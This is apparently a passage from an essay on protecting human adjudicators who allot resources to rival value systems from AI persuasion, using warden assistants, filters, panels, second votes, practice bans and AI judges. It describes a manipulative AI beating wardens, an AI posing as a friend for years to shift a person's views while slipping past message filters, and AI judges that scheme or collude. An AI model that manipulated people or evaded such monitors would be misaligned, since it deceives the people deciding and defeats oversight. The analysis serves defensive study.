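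The assistant may not need to be as capable as the advocates. In simulations where AI models replaced the participants, the manipulative AI succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. A warden no more capable than the model it protected cut this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. Organisers could therefore use a small, openly published model that both sides had examined. However, the AI stand-ins poorly predicted what people did, and nobody had trained the manipulative AI to get past the warden. If the assistant were openly published, an advocate could practise against a copy until it stopped objecting.

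A very wide gap might make any assistant useless. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a fictional account of how people might lose control of AI, watchdog systems can at first explain which dangers are real, but as the world becomes more complicated, people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones. Some auditors report no problem, while more sceptical ones always report a problem but can never show it in a way humans understand. An adjudicator with a sceptical assistant of this kind would get the same warning about P and Q.

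### Persuasion too slow to flag

An advocate's supporters might also start persuading a future adjudicator long before the hearing. They could tell an AI system to chat with her for years under a friend's name, until she accepts the moral theory behind System P. Every message would look like ordinary conversation about right and wrong, so a filter screening her messages would have to distinguish these from the messages of a friend who simply likes philosophy.

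One hopeful argument is that a filter could protect adjudicators from misleading messages. If an attacker can predict that a message will mislead an adjudicator, an equally capable filter should be able to predict it too. The attacker also has to keep pushing in one direction, so its messages should show a pattern.

Say that an ordinary message is equally likely to move her towards P or away from it, typically by about one point on a 100-point scale. An AI that drafts ten such messages and sends the one most favourable to P moves her by about 1.5 points each time. After 20 messages, she has moved 31 points, while chance would rarely move her more than 9. (These figures assume a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.)

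But the filter receives only the message the attacker sent, not the nine the attacker rejected. Detecting the campaign therefore requires knowing that an honest conversation would have left her views roughly unchanged. If there are good arguments for a view, honest conversation will also move her steadily toward it. Telling the two apart requires knowing which arguments are good, and in philosophy there may be no agreed way to find out.

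A filter could instead learn what her friends normally say and flag anything unusual. That would catch some impostors, but it would also flag a friend who had sincerely changed his mind. If people relied on such filters for long, a new moral view could spread only as far as the filters allowed, and the first people to defend Q would look like victims of an attack.

### Panels and second votes

Several adjudicators who vote separately are harder to manipulate than one, if different arguments work on different people. How much this helps depends on their initial views. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, the advocates' net effect had a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds. Suppose this variation comes from individual adjudicators reacting independently.

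| Who decides | Chance of admitting P | Chance of admitting Q |
|---|---|---|
| One adjudicator who starts at 10% | 18% | 36% |
| Majority of nine who start at 10% | 1% | 20% |
| Majority of nine who start at 50% | 24% | 76% |
| Seven of nine who start at 50% | 2% | 26% |

A panel that shares one person's disgust protects P's victims very well, but it excludes Q more often than she would alone. The rates of the two errors, admitting P and excluding Q, add up to a little over 80% for both her and the panel. With members who start undecided, the sum falls to 48%, but P gets in almost a quarter of the time. Requiring seven votes out of nine removes most of that risk, but also most of Q's chance of being admitted. Diversity therefore helps mainly if it adds people who don't start out disgusted, and even then someone has to decide how to trade one error off against the other.

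A second vote some months later would give the effect of persuasion time to fade. Suppose an adjudicator started at 40 and the hearing moved her to 53. If that shift faded as much as shifts in views about British policies did, she would return to about 42 and vote to exclude.

A second vote on its own mostly restores what the adjudicator thought before the hearing, which protects P's victims and harms Q's members. It does so whether the arguments were good or bad, because nothing suggests that bad ones fade faster. AI kept 14% of its original effect and human persuaders kept 5%, although Hackenburg and colleagues had thought AI's effects might fade faster because long, rapid messages leave less time to find fault with them.

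Rereading the written record before the second vote should help an adjudicator, because a good argument can persuade her again and she has had time to look for flaws in a bad one. The advocates must have no contact with her between the votes. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that a persuader doesn't need to change someone's mind permanently if that person keeps coming back for advice before the effect wears off.

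### Burdens of proof and trial shares

The earlier 90% threshold for admission assumed that wrongful admission is nine times as bad as wrongful exclusion. If wrongful admission is *r* times as bad, the threshold is *r*/(1 + *r*). If the adjudicator could reverse an admission early enough to avoid nine tenths of the harm, *r* would fall from 9 to 0.9 and the threshold from 90% to 47%.

A trial share could help System Q a great deal. A few thousand volunteers might be remade near Earth, where investigators could interview them for decades, while the rest of Q's share stayed in reserve so that nobody else could claim it. Holding it in reserve would lose fairly little, since reaching distant galaxies would take a very long time anyway.

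Nobody should run a trial of System P's central practice, because ending the trial would not help the minds that had already suffered in it. Giving P a smaller share would not solve the problem either, because each victim would suffer as much as before. An adjudicator who compromised whenever she felt unsure would give a small share to every abhorrent system whose advocate could raise a doubt.

Limits on reapplying fit well with trials. Organisers could refuse a new hearing unless the applicants had new evidence, not just a new argument. Q's holders could then return with ten more years of interviews, but the rule would probably keep out P's holders, who would likely have only another proof. It would also unfairly block an excluded group that was right but had argued badly the first time.

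### Barring practices instead of value systems

Perhaps adjudicators should apply a short list of forbidden practices to everyone instead of judging whole value systems. The first item might be creating minds in order to make them suffer. Those who hold P could then keep a share and use it for anything not on the list.

This has a large advantage unrelated to persuasion. Because the accused keep their share, a rival gains no resources by calling them abhorrent.

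It would also limit P's advocate to arguing about whether the plan breaks the bar, since nothing said in a hearing could repeal it. And the bar might win wide support. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests that under common-sense morality, distant space matters little as long as nobody uses it for anything too "ghastly", such as giant torture chambers.

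The wording would need care. P's holders will say that the minds they create feel nothing, so the bar has to cover any mind with a serious chance of suffering and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to create one. A loosely worded bar could forbid far too much, even having children, since parents know their children will suffer at times. The purpose of the suffering therefore has to matter. People could also add things to the list because they find them disgusting. If the list forbade "destroying human nature", it would exclude Q before anyone considered the arguments for it.

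The ban's greatest weakness may be that it is hard to enforce. P's holders could accept it, take their galaxies, and create their victims where no inspector would arrive for millions of years. Inspecting their probes before launch would make this harder, but the plan could still change on the way. Excluding P entirely would avoid that risk.

### Handing the verdict to an AI

The remaining option is to replace the human adjudicator. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, not just adjudicate, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people.

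He requires strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. They should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences and remain willing to change their minds for good reasons. They should be far more intelligent than people and have a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company.

He accepts a period in which people decide with AI advice, but opposes a permanent human veto. He says that giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve Carlsen's play. In a hearing, an AI judge could follow the arguments about consciousness and identity that no human can follow, and it might not share the disgust that threatens Q.

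The chess comparison doesn't explain how people could recognize a better moral judge. They know that Carlsen plays better than they do because he wins, but a moral judge has no such results to show. An AI that can prove difficult theorems might still be poor at ethics. In a Forethought interview, the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed whether AI's wisdom will lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. In Adelstein's Forethought interview, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires.

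The judge's values matter too. Bentham's Bulldog would tell the AI systems to pursue what is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise a compromise among reasonable human values. He imagines a parliament where each moral theory gets seats in proportion to how many people would hold it after reflection. But somebody has to decide which values count as reasonable. If P doesn't count, the people who wrote the instructions have already excluded it. If P does count, it gets seats as long as a few people would still hold it after reflection.

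Training might also reintroduce the disgust. The Forethought interview discusses the risk that people will select against AI moral reasoning when its results seem weird to them, which could lock in something mediocre. A judge trained that way might reject Q because its trainers would have rejected it.

Whoever controls an AI judge could also change its values and so decide every case at once. Bentham's Bulldog suggests letting AI systems from rival companies decide only when they agree, while investigators look for collusion. If each of three judges had an independent 5% chance of wrongly admitting P, all three would do so about once in 8,000 hearings, but this could rise to once in 20 if they had learned the same mistake from similar training data. Requiring agreement would also exclude Q whenever one judge objected.

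He would make an early handover reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. That might work while people still had the power to enforce the result. If AI systems ran the courts, the police and the economy, the process would work only if they obeyed the result.

A more modest arrangement would use AI systems as investigators and leave the vote to people. The systems could design the interviews with Q's members, examine P's plans and check each other's work. A mistaken or captured investigator could not decide the case alone, though the gap between advocates and adjudicators on the theory of consciousness would remain.

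### P and Q under a combination of remedies

Suppose organisers ban creating minds to suffer, and the ban covers any mind with a serious chance of suffering. Advocates make a limited number of written claims about whether a plan would break the ban. Nine adjudicators have help from an openly published assistant and independent investigators. They vote separately, then reread the record and vote again six months later. A value system that passes gets part of its share on trial, and the rest stays in reserve.

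The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of what the limits and the investigators might achieve for a single adjudicator. With matched advocates and a format advantage of 2 for admission, P got in 23% of the time and Q 69%. If the limits and the assistant halve the format advantage to 1, and the investigators double the merits the adjudicator can see from 1 to 2 in each direction, P's log-odds become −2.2 − 2 + 1 = −3.2, or a 4% chance. Q's are −2.2 + 2 + 1 = 0.8, so its chance stays at 69%. If the investigators learn nothing new about P, because nobody can observe whether its victims would suffer, P's chance is 10%.

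P's advocate would file its proof that the minds feel nothing. The adjudicators could not check the proof, but they would only have to ask whether it rules out a serious chance of suffering, and a long proof with uncertain premises does not. P's holders would keep the right to use a share for other things. They could still succeed with a false proof that also fooled the investigators, or by breaking the ban once they were out of reach.

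Q's advocate would have to show that the remaking is voluntary and that nobody creates minds in order to hurt them, but it would not have to make anyone like Q. Interviews and records could largely settle both points. The trial would then show how the remade members fare, though not whether they are still the same people. Q would still lose if most of the panel let their disgust decide what counts as suffering.

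The bar also covers only the practices that its drafters thought of. A later value system's plan might include something just as cruel that nobody had imagined, and the plan would break no rule.
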